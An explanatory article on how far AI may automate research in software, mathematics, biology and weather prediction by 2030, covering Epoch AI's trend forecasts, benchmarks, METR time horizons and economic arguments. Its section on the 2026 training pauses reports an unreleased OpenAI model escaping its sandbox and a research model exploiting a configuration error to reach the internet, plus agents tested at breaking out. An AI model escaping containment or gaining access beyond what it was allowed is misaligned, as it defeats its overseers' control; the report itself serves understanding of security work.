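# Automating scientific research with AI: software, mathematics, biology and weather prediction by 2030

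## What automating research means

Automating scientific research means giving AI systems work that researchers would otherwise do themselves, such as reading papers, writing analysis code, proving theorems, planning experiments or predicting the shape of a molecule. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), sorts the uses of AI in science by maturity. Scientists have used machine learning to model their data for several decades, and the practice is now common. Systems that help with a scientist's workflow, for example by finding literature or designing experiments, are newer and spread considerably in 2025. Systems that make discoveries with little human guidance are still at an early stage.

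By 2026, scientists commonly used AI in their work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed more than 600 scientists, and nearly half reported using some form of AI every day. It is harder to say how much of research AI could take over by 2030, partly because "automating research" can mean anything from a quicker literature search to a laboratory without scientists.

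### The steps of a research project

Suppose a team of biologists wants cells to make a protein that they do not normally make. The team has to insert a short stretch of DNA into a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genetic instructions into cells. From first idea to published paper, the work runs roughly like this:

| Step | What the team does | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Decides which protein is worth the effort | Desk |
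| Reading | Finds out what others have tried | Desk |
| Designing | Picks the DNA sequence, plans how to join the pieces and grow the bacteria that copy them | Desk |
| Experimenting | Mixes, cultures, and repeats whatever failed | Physical |
| Analysing | Turns measurements into a result | Desk |
| Checking | Goes over the analysis, then repeats the experiment | Desk and physical |
| Publishing | Writes the paper and answers reviewers | Desk |

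Desk research is work with text, data and code. The physical steps here happen in a wet lab, where people handle biological or chemical materials. In software or mathematics, nearly every row would be desk work, since the "experiment" is running a program or trying out an argument. Real projects also repeat steps. For example, a team may return to the design after a culture fails.

In a July 2026 test close to this example, researchers asked Biomni, a system from the start-up Phylo, to plan such an insertion. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Biomni chose the sequence, worked out how to assemble the fragments, planned the bacterial culture and specified a way to tell whether the insertion had worked. Biomni covered one row of the table thoroughly but did none of the bench work, although a co-founder of Phylo described this as the whole process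 from beginning to end. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, cautions that AI-written protocols often look complete but turn out to be unreliable.

Scientists' use of AI is uneven across the other rows too. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked the model what to investigate, but once they were working on a specific question, they usually brought their own idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. Scientists and AI can also share the work of analysis. 张 describes a Stanford geneticist who gave the AI system Kosmos a dataset of 30 million rows. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of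 DNA region. After she corrected it, the analysis found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed.

### Tasks, jobs and fields

An AI system automates a task when it completes the task to a usable standard without a person doing the work. Much of the AI that scientists now use doesn't do this and is better called a "research assistant", a system that does parts of the research while a researcher directs and checks it. Such a system can still help a lot. OpenAI surveyed 251 scientists, who estimated that research coding takes about three times as long without AI and generating ideas about twice as long, according to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026). About 45% also said that they have to spend time checking or correcting the answers. These figures are self-reported by people who chose to join a free ChatGPT programme, and OpenAI,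 which makes ChatGPT, collected them in a study that had not yet been peer reviewed.

Automating a researcher's job requires much more, because the AI system would have to do every task in it. Stanford HAI found that AI systems do well on isolated subtasks but struggle with the multistep workflows of actual biological research. It based this on scores from 2025 or earlier, some of them from models that are now long out of date. Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, though the AI systems' work was of a higher standard. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported in November on a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories, which found that the agents produced rigorous research but that it was less novel than human work and they still needed human guidance.

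Speeding up a field is different again, because a field advances by whole projects. Some invented numbers make the point. If coding takes 30 days of a 100-day project and AI makes coding three times as fast, the project takes 80 days, a speed-up of 1.25. If coding became instant, the project would still take 70 days. In general, when AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

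and however large *k* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*). The slow steps that remain are the bottleneck: they limit the whole process however fast the others get.

Scientists' own reports fit this picture. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, scientists said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI output. Hall's *Scientific American* article, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, draws the same contrast from that study.

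The formula assumes that the slow steps take as long as they did before, but AI can sometimes shorten them by reducing the number of experiments worth doing, even though each one takes as long as before. *A new golden age of discovery*, a Google DeepMind essay (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of AlphaMissense, which predicts whether a single-letter change in human DNA is likely to cause disease. It classified 89% of 71 million possible variants as likely harmful or likely benign, so laboratories can focus their experiments on the variants most likely to cause disease. A field could also run more projects in parallel, but this has limits. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report which argues that, even with millions of virtual researchers, constraints on parallel work could delay runaway progress.

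### Specialised models, general-purpose models and agents

A specialised model learns from one kind of scientific data and makes one kind of prediction. The best-known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Griffin and colleagues note that finding a single structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. The AlphaFold database offers 200 million predicted structures for free. But AlphaFold cannot summarise a paper or suggest which protein to study.

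A general-purpose large language model such as Google's Gemini learns from a very broad body of text and other data, and the same model can draft a paragraph, debug a script or explain a theorem. Scientists seem to want both general-purpose and specialised models. Codreanu and colleagues studied a sample of 15 million Gemini interactions and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised models. They found that scientists used language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, new data and classifications.

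An agent, such as Biomni, is an AI system that takes many steps with tools to reach a goal. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research organisation METR publishes its measurements of AI agents, describes the usual design as a general-purpose model plus a "scaffold", which is software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a program. The scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next, until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. One of the tools can be a specialised model. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 forecast by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suggests that the best biology assistants may work this way, calling on AlphaFold when they need a structure.

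Agents also tend to fail on long chains of steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, would finish only 36% of its 20-step projects. Noticing and fixing its own errors therefore matters about as much as skill at any one step.

### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real problem reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The AI system receives the code and the report and writes a fix. The score is the percentage of problems for which the fix passes automatic tests. FrontierMath contains difficult mathematical questions whose answers are numbers or short expressions, so a program can mark them too.

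Tests that are easy to mark have drawbacks. Epoch AI points out that almost all the SWE-bench Verified problems involve small repairs to one or two files, and that a system may reach a correct numerical answer by brute force. Scoring rules can also reward the wrong thing. According to Griffin and colleagues, Google DeepMind's weather team learned that a vague forecast of rain over a wide area can lose fewer points than a sharp forecast that places a storm slightly off its true position.

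A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. This can happen below 100%, since some tasks contain errors, and well before the systems have mastered the underlying skill. A benchmark is also uninformative while every system scores no better than chance, because nobody can tell how far the systems are from success. Benchmarks are informative between these extremes. Even there, scores rise steeply partly because benchmark makers mostly choose tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two, as METR (2026) acknowledges of its own work.

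### What a time horizon measures

A percentage score has no natural unit, and 60% on one benchmark may be harder to reach than 90% on another. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed human working time as the unit. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

To measure it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. (For some tasks it has only estimates.) An agent then attempts every task six times. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

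*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes 80%; with *β* = 1 it comes to a quarter of *h*. Because both figures come off one curve with only two parameters, the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement.

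A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though people often read it as two hours of unsupervised work. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are based on a competent newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who would be slower than somebody who already knows the code.

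For research, the most important limits of time horizons are the low success rate they assume and the narrow range of tasks they cover. METR warns that some tasks are worth delegating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a 50% horizon of several hours does not mean that a scientist can delegate every shorter task. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained software work with clear criteria for success. When its researchers applied the method to other domains, horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. A horizon measured on code is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would perform in a wet lab.

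### Four fields and four views

Epoch AI tests its forecast on software, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction, which differ in how quickly people can check results, how much training data exists and how much the work depends on the physical world. Software is the easiest case because it has short cycles of trial and error and abundant code to learn from, and Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* notes that it needs no wet-lab experiments or clinical trials. Mathematics needs no laboratory either, but long proofs are slow to check by hand, and mathematicians publish finished arguments without the failed attempts that a model might learn from. Molecular biology needs experiments both to test predictions and to collect the data behind them. Weather prediction has decades of global records, and forecasters find out within days or weeks whether they were right, though better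 data may require new instruments in the field.

These fields suit AI better than, say, ecology, where Stanford HAI describes the training data as sparse and biased towards well-studied species. But people who follow the subject closely disagree about what 2030 will look like. Epoch AI extends past trends in computing power and benchmark scores, and expects AI assistants for desk research in many sciences by then. Proponents of broad automation think AI's larger economic effects will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, with research automated alongside it. Others expect AI companies to automate their own research first, which would speed up progress in AI and then in everything else. Sceptics of rapid change answer that science can move only as fast as experiments, trials and institutions allow, so making ideas and analysis easier to produce would mostly add to the backlog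 of ideas waiting to be tested.

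## The forecast from trends: assistants for desk research by 2030

Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, which David Owen wrote for Epoch AI. AI companies have trained their largest models with rapidly growing amounts of computing power, and the models have become more capable. If both trends continue, Epoch AI argues, scientists in many fields will have useful AI assistants for desk research by 2030, while physical laboratory work will change less. The views are Epoch AI's own, though some of the report's main examples of success, such as AlphaFold, come from Google DeepMind.

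### Why the trends might continue

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest models of 2030 would need about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, or roughly 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have taken more than 3,000 years to perform that many. Epoch AI compares the increase to the one between GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023).

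A lack of investment could stop this growth. A cluster for such a training run would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of yearly US output. AI companies could afford this if their revenues kept tripling every year, and Epoch AI thinks the expense would be worthwhile if AI made a large share of office work more productive. Epoch AI still names investment as its largest uncertainty, because investors must commit money years before they see a return.

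Epoch AI considers other limits less severe. Companies may run out of public human-written text before 2030, but they can also train on images, video and model-generated text, which works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding. Electricity is unlikely to run short before 2028. After that, companies could build solar plants with batteries or off-grid gas plants, or spread one training run over several data centres. Epoch AI also doubts that better algorithms will make all this compute unnecessary, because compute has grown even as algorithms have become more efficient. It thinks companies would probably want to use more compute if algorithms began to improve faster.

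Differences in training compute account for a little under half of the variation in models' scores on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions (R² = 0.45). Algorithms, data and chance account for the rest. Epoch AI finds that the first models beyond GPT-4's scale improved on benchmarks about as much as their extra compute would predict, and that once models score above chance on a task, they usually keep improving as companies scale them up. It disagrees with critics who say that scaling has "hit a wall", though it agrees that each further step costs more and is harder to build.

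The forecast also assumes that a higher benchmark score means a more useful system. This is the weakest part of the argument, and Epoch AI is fairly open about it. Developers can tune a model to a popular benchmark, and rewording a question slightly can lower a model's score. Epoch AI replies that developers also tuned models to older benchmarks, and those models still became more useful as their scores rose. Programmers widely use and pay for coding assistants, which is independent evidence for software, but in 2025 Epoch AI had mostly individual accounts for mathematics and biology.

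Epoch AI calls this forecast a minimal baseline. It is minimal in that it excludes abilities that models have not yet begun to show and any acceleration from AI systems doing AI research. But it would be too high if companies stopped scaling, or if benchmark scores turned out to be a poor guide to performance on real work.

### Three claims about assistants

Epoch AI makes three claims about research assistants in 2030, in order of certainty. The first is that scientists will almost certainly have assistants at least comparable to the ones programmers had in 2025. Such an assistant makes suggestions relevant to the current work, finds information and completes small, well-defined tasks. A scientist's assistant would also need to combine findings from a large and inconsistent literature, whereas a coding assistant mostly works within one project. The claim already looked safe by late 2026,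 when nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues were using AI every day.

Epoch AI thinks it likely, though less certain, that these assistants will raise productivity by at least 10–20% on tasks that involve no experiments. The figure comes from field experiments in which Cui and colleagues measured the effects of Copilot, an early coding assistant, on software developers from late 2023. Epoch AI also cites a review of seven studies. In six of them, programmers using AI worked 20–70% faster or produced that much more. In the seventh, by Becker and colleagues, AI slowed programmers down by about 20%, and Epoch AI says this study may have had the most careful method.

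Extending this to science is uncertain because a mathematician's or biologist's tasks may be harder to automate than a programmer's, as Epoch AI concedes. A productivity gain on desk tasks also speeds up a whole project by less. If desk work takes up half of a project and becomes 10–20% more productive, the project finishes only 5–8% sooner. Epoch AI's full report gives 10–20% as a minimum for 2030, while its online summary says that assistants would "eventually" lead to a gain of that size.

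The least certain claim is that the effects could be much larger, and Epoch AI does not quantify it. The Copilot experiments tested tools from 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Epoch AI also cites METR's finding that the time horizon of software agents was growing about 3.3-fold a year.

### Fitting a curve to record scores

To predict when AI systems will solve a benchmark, Epoch AI collects scores from leaderboards and from companies' announcements of new models. It keeps only the scores that were plausibly records when they appeared, because it wants to track the best available system. It then rescales them so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect score:

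rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, chance is 25%, so a raw score of 62.5% becomes 0.5.

Next, Epoch AI fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then flattens as it nears the top:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *p* is the rescaled score at time *t*, *m* is the date at which *p* reaches one half, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by the same factor every year, so it is easy to work an example by hand.

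Suppose the record score is 20% one year and 50% the next. The odds have grown fourfold in a year, from 1:4 to 1:1. If they keep growing at that rate, the record will reach 95%, or odds of 19:1, about 2.1 years after the second score (ln 19 / ln 4).

If a tenth of the questions have wrong answer keys, no system can score above 90%. The two scores are then 22% and 56% of what is achievable, and the odds are growing by a factor of about 4.4 a year. The record reaches 95% of the true ceiling after about 1.8 years. The raw score is then 85.5% and will hardly rise further. Somebody who assumed a ceiling of 100% would have expected 85.5% after 1.3 years and 95% after 2.1, and could easily mistake the effect of the faulty questions for a slowdown in AI.

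RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, has no known maximum score. A score of 0 matches the code that each system starts with and 1 matches human experts, but systems can score above 1. Epoch AI's forecast used 1.5 as the maximum, the low end of the estimates. A later Epoch AI analysis averaged the estimated maximum for each problem and got 1.82. The best score at the end of 2025, 1.13 on five of the seven problems, is 75% of the lower maximum and 62% of the higher one.

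Small errors in the scores change the forecast too, especially when scores are low. In the first example, a second score of 45% would increase the time to reach 95% from 2.1 to 2.7 years, and a score of 55% would reduce it to 1.7. If the record had instead gone from 2% to 4%, the curve would reach 95% after 8.6 more years, but a second score of 6% would reduce this to 5.0. Epoch AI therefore trusts the method most once scores have reached the middle of the range.

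Epoch AI draws a 90% prediction interval around each curve, a band that should contain nine out of ten future scores if the sigmoid is the right shape and the errors follow a normal distribution. Epoch AI warns that the true uncertainty is larger. The fit also uses dates but not compute, so if companies slowed their scaling, the forecast would not change until lower scores came in.

### What the curves leave out

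Extrapolating a trend gives no useful date for an ability that no AI system has begun to show. In 2025, Epoch AI gave the example of proving a substantial new theorem without human help. It also saw no clear progress yet on BixBench, which tests whether AI systems can carry out a whole analysis of biological data. Such abilities can arrive suddenly. Scores on several benchmarks jumped when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many researchers had expected that models would need to make better use of compute while answering, but they could not have predicted from earlier scores when this would happen.

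Epoch AI knew of no benchmark that properly covered building a large piece of software, such as a new database, from broad requirements, or answering open-ended questions in biology, which includes proposing hypotheses and choosing experiments to test them. Benchmark writers need tasks whose answers they can check, and answers to good research questions are hard to check. So the forecast is partly about assistants because their tasks are the ones people have learned to measure. Epoch AI does not try to predict when AI will match skilled people at every intellectual task, because it doesn't know which of the current gaps more scaling would close.

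### From a high score to everyday use

Even an AI system that solves a benchmark may go unused. Epoch AI considers four conditions for putting it to work in research:

- **Reliability.** Researchers can live with errors that they can find cheaply. A programmer can run a test, and a mathematician can have a computer check a formal proof, but a wrong prediction about a molecule may come to light only in the laboratory.
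- **Fit with the workflow.** Adopting an AI system often means rearranging many connected tasks. This is easier where mistakes do little harm and feedback comes quickly.
- **Cost.** Researchers pay both for running the model and for changing how they work.
- **Specialist data.** Some AI systems need measurements that are slow or expensive to collect, such as how pairs of molecules interact.

Epoch AI rates each field on these conditions, using ticks and crosses. In words, its 2025 ratings come to this:

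| Use of AI | Reliability | Fit with workflow | Cost | Specialist data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Manageable | Manageable | Manageable | Manageable |
| Mathematics | Probably manageable | Unclear | Manageable | Probably manageable |
| Predicting molecules | Serious obstacle | Manageable | Manageable | Serious obstacle |
| Biology desk research | Possible obstacle | Probably manageable | Manageable | Probably manageable |
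| Weather prediction | Unclear | Manageable | Probably manageable | Probably manageable |

Cost is the only condition that Epoch AI rates as manageable or probably manageable everywhere. The price of running a model at a given level of ability had been falling at least tenfold a year, although harder problems may need longer and more expensive runs. Epoch AI's estimates also suggest that there would be enough chips. The world has about three billion workers, who work a third of the time, and AI could help with perhaps a quarter of their tasks. If each worker needed the equivalent of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, during those tasks, the world would need 250 million. On current trends it would have 600 million by 2030, with at least half available for running models rather than training them.

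The ratings are judgements and do not predict who will adopt AI first. Predicting molecules has two serious obstacles, yet biologists were already using AlphaFold widely in 2025. They could do so because they use predicted structures to help choose which experiments to run, and a prediction can be useful for that even if it is sometimes wrong. An AI system that worked without supervision would have to be much more reliable.

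### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Some shorter-term AI forecasts can already be checked, unlike those for 2030. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Epoch AI then compared their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Start | Median forecast | Result |
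|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Difficult mathematics questions | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters did well on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. They missed Cybench by 20 points and SWE-bench Verified by 7, but these errors are about equally large on a sigmoid, where a few points near the top represent as much progress as many points in the middle. Measured by the logarithm of the odds, which rises steadily along a sigmoid, AI systems made about twice as much progress on Cybench as the median forecaster expected, and about half as much on SWE-bench Verified. In the worked example, a twofold error in the rate of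 progress would move the date of a 95% score from 2.1 years away to either 1.1 or 4.2.

The survey tests Epoch AI's method only indirectly, since the forecasters could use any method they liked, but the Cybench error is some evidence for trend extrapolation. Judging from the few dozen people who explained their forecasts, the numbers were low partly because people considered how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. They also expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, several forecasters expected scores to climb quickly to about 90%, where they thought the benchmark would saturate. Epoch AI found that the many models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems. The remaining 13% may be very hard or may be faulty, and it isn't possible to tell which from a score alone.

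AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not a representative sample of experts. But those who expected such machines later predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them sooner. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence about how soon AI will transform research.

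Forecasts of real-world effects were less accurate, with errors in both directions. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that these revenues grew about 4.8-fold in a year, whereas *AI in 2030* had extrapolated threefold growth. Forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. But they expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. A forecaster can therefore be right about the scores and still misjudge how people will use the systems, and that use matters most for research.

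### The training pauses of 2026

The forecast assumed that companies would keep scaling, and in its first year investors put up little resistance. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The AI companies themselves interrupted scaling, because of safety and security concerns.

OpenAI paused training twice. In August it halted frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI was training again by September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped again. During this second pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses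 they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further vulnerabilities in a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

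On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and the delay was still in force in early December. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Smaller research projects have continued, which UA.News says will make up for some of the lost time.

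Six weeks is a short time in a forecast about 2030, although Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows by about 19% in six weeks and by less than 5% in 11 days. A company that never caught up after a six-week delay would train each later model with about 16% less compute than the trend implies. Losing about a year and a half of growth would turn Epoch AI's thousandfold increase into a hundredfold one. The difference between fourfold and fivefold annual growth also matters far more than a six-week delay, because it compounds to a factor of three after five years.

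Longer or repeated delays could still break the trend. Epoch AI listed tight regulation among the most credible reasons scaling might depart from the trend. Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports, but he wants federal law to require companies to assess the risks before each new training run. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees will follow. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become. Such limits could hold back what AI systems can do even if companies had the money, chips and electricity to keep scaling.

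## Why focus on research, and the case for broad automation

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concentrates on research mainly because leading AI developers have named it as a goal, even though most workers are not researchers and most of the tasks AI could take over have nothing to do with science. Altman has written that AI's effect on scientific progress may "surpass everything else". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has talked of curing all diseases, and Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" gives biology and neuroscience a large place among AI's benefits. Such statements are partly advertising, but these people also decide which abilities their companies work on, so their statements are some evidence of what the companies will try to automate.

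Research is also worth studying because its results can raise productivity in other industries and researchers' time is expensive. Researchers adopt new tools quickly, and many of their tasks have benchmarks that show how fast AI is improving. But benchmarks are no longer a strong reason to prefer research, because ordinary work has them too. For example, OpenAI's GDPval tests AI systems on tasks from a wide range of occupations. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval while the economic effects of AI remained small.

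These reasons for focusing on research don't show that AI will automate it first, or that automating it would be worth more than automating other work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against both claims in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Either claim could be true without the other, since AI could take over research late and still do most of its good there, or take it over early and add little to the economy. Erdil and Barnett draw on the history of economic growth to argue about the value of automating research, and on what researchers' jobs involve to argue about when it will happen relative to other work.

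### How much growth comes from research

US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Economists divide such growth into parts. One part comes from giving workers more and better equipment, which economists call capital deepening. Another is growth in total factor productivity, meaning extra output that more labour and capital cannot explain. This grew by about 0.8% a year, and Erdil and Barnett credit research with half of it. They take the contribution of firms' research from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and that of public research from a study by Fieldhouse and Mertens. In round numbers, their accounting looks like this:

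| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share of productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Research paid for by firms | 0.2 | About 10% |
| Publicly funded research | 0.2 | About 10% |
| More capital per worker | About 0.95 | About half |
| Everything else, such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge | About 0.55 | About 30% |

Research therefore explains about 20% of productivity growth. Epoch AI adds that labour productivity accounts for about half of GDP growth, which would mean research accounts for about a tenth. Half looks too low, since it would mean that US GDP had grown by 3.8% a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, assumes that without AI the US economy would grow by 2% a year, with 1.67 points coming from output per worker. On those proportions,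 research would account for about a sixth of GDP growth, which is still a small share.

Erdil and Barnett then compare what the economy would gain from more research and from more labour of every kind. They use each input's elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Labour's elasticity is about 0.6 in the US, and they estimate that research's is about a fifth as large. If these figures held for large changes, doubling all labour would raise output by 52% (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52), while doubling research would raise it by 9%. Matching the effect of doubled labour would take 32 times as much research. They also consider a research elasticity of 0.3, which follows from an influential study by Bloom and colleagues if research causes all growth in total factor productivity. At that elasticity, it would take four times as much research.

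The choice between these figures matters a great deal, because the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett cite this as a reason to automate labour broadly, since the economy gains most from automating whatever it pays most for. But it also makes extra research labour cheap by comparison. If AI workers cost the same whatever they did, quadrupling research labour would cost about 15% as much as doubling all labour, while a 32-fold increase would cost 55% more. So broad automation is the better buy with the lower elasticity, and research may be with the higher one. (Research also needs laboratories and equipment, which this comparison leaves out.)

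Critics of Erdil and Barnett object that the historical shares come from a world in which researchers are scarce. It takes decades to raise and train a scientist, who can then do only a few hours of hard thinking a day. AI could remove those limits, and there is no precedent for what would happen next. Erdil and Barnett answer that people have long automated parts of research, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and, more recently, coding assistants, and that science has not sped up dramatically, as one would expect if the remaining tasks became bottlenecks. This history is weaker evidence about AI agents, which were new when Erdil and Barnett wrote in 2025 and which few laboratories had reorganised their work around.

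Growth accounting also gives research little credit for the equipment it makes possible. When a hospital buys an MRI scanner and becomes more productive, the accounts record the gain as capital deepening, even though somebody first had to invent the scanner. Epoch AI acknowledges this but replies that, at any given time, more growth has come from spreading existing inventions than from starting new research. That is a good argument about the next few years but a poor one about the long run, because less research would eventually leave fewer inventions to spread.

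Another objection is that GDP is a poor measure of what research is worth. A cure for cancer would probably matter far more to people than its effect on output suggests. A government that fears falling behind a rival might also care more about research on chips, cybersecurity and weapons than about faster growth. Better chips would allow companies to run more AI systems, which could then help design the next chips. Erdil and Barnett's argument is about economic value and doesn't directly address these points, but they expect ordinary automation to speed up science too, for example by building the infrastructure that experiments rely on.

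A company keeps only part of the value of its research, because competitors and customers benefit too. It therefore has less reason to use AI for research than the value to society would justify, and more reason to use it for work whose full benefit it can keep. This part of the argument holds even if research is worth much more than the growth accounts suggest.

### What a researcher's job requires

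Research might still come first if it were unusually easy to automate. Reasoning models do well at mathematics, coding and analysis. Many people think of these as the core of a scientist's work, but Erdil and Barnett disagree. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and judged that only six need nothing beyond abstract reasoning, in which they include writing and coding. The six include writing journal articles and applying for grants, but only one of the five most important tasks, standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures. The other four include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

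Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations. Many required physical presence or skilled use of a computer's graphical interface. To do a researcher's whole job, an AI system would therefore have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with colleagues, complete long projects and run experiments. A system that could do all this could also do most other jobs. They conclude that AI will automate a large share of ordinary work before it can fully take over research.

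A small test in early 2026 supports their point about the breadth of the job. A researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand three pieces of work to AI agents, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each:

| Task | Result | Date by which the researcher gave AI a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for a complex economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
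| Analyse survey results and write an article about them | An article with so many small errors that rewriting it was easier | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The copying takes a person about two tedious hours, yet the researcher expected agents to master it later than rebuilding the economic model. Research jobs include many such chores. The researcher also expected the job to change as agents improved. For example, if AI wrote better podcast questions than the staff, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. These are one person's impressions and forecasts, and agents have improved since, so the pattern is more informative than the dates.

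Erdil and Barnett's argument is weaker against partial automation. It concerns the date when AI can do everything a researcher does, whereas Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 is about assistants that do some of the desk work and don't need to handle toxic materials. Erdil and Barnett's task labels are also rough guesses. They marked planning and directing medical studies as beyond abstract reasoning, but an AI system could do much of the planning while a person did the directing. And the physical tasks that matter so much in medicine hardly exist in mathematics or software.

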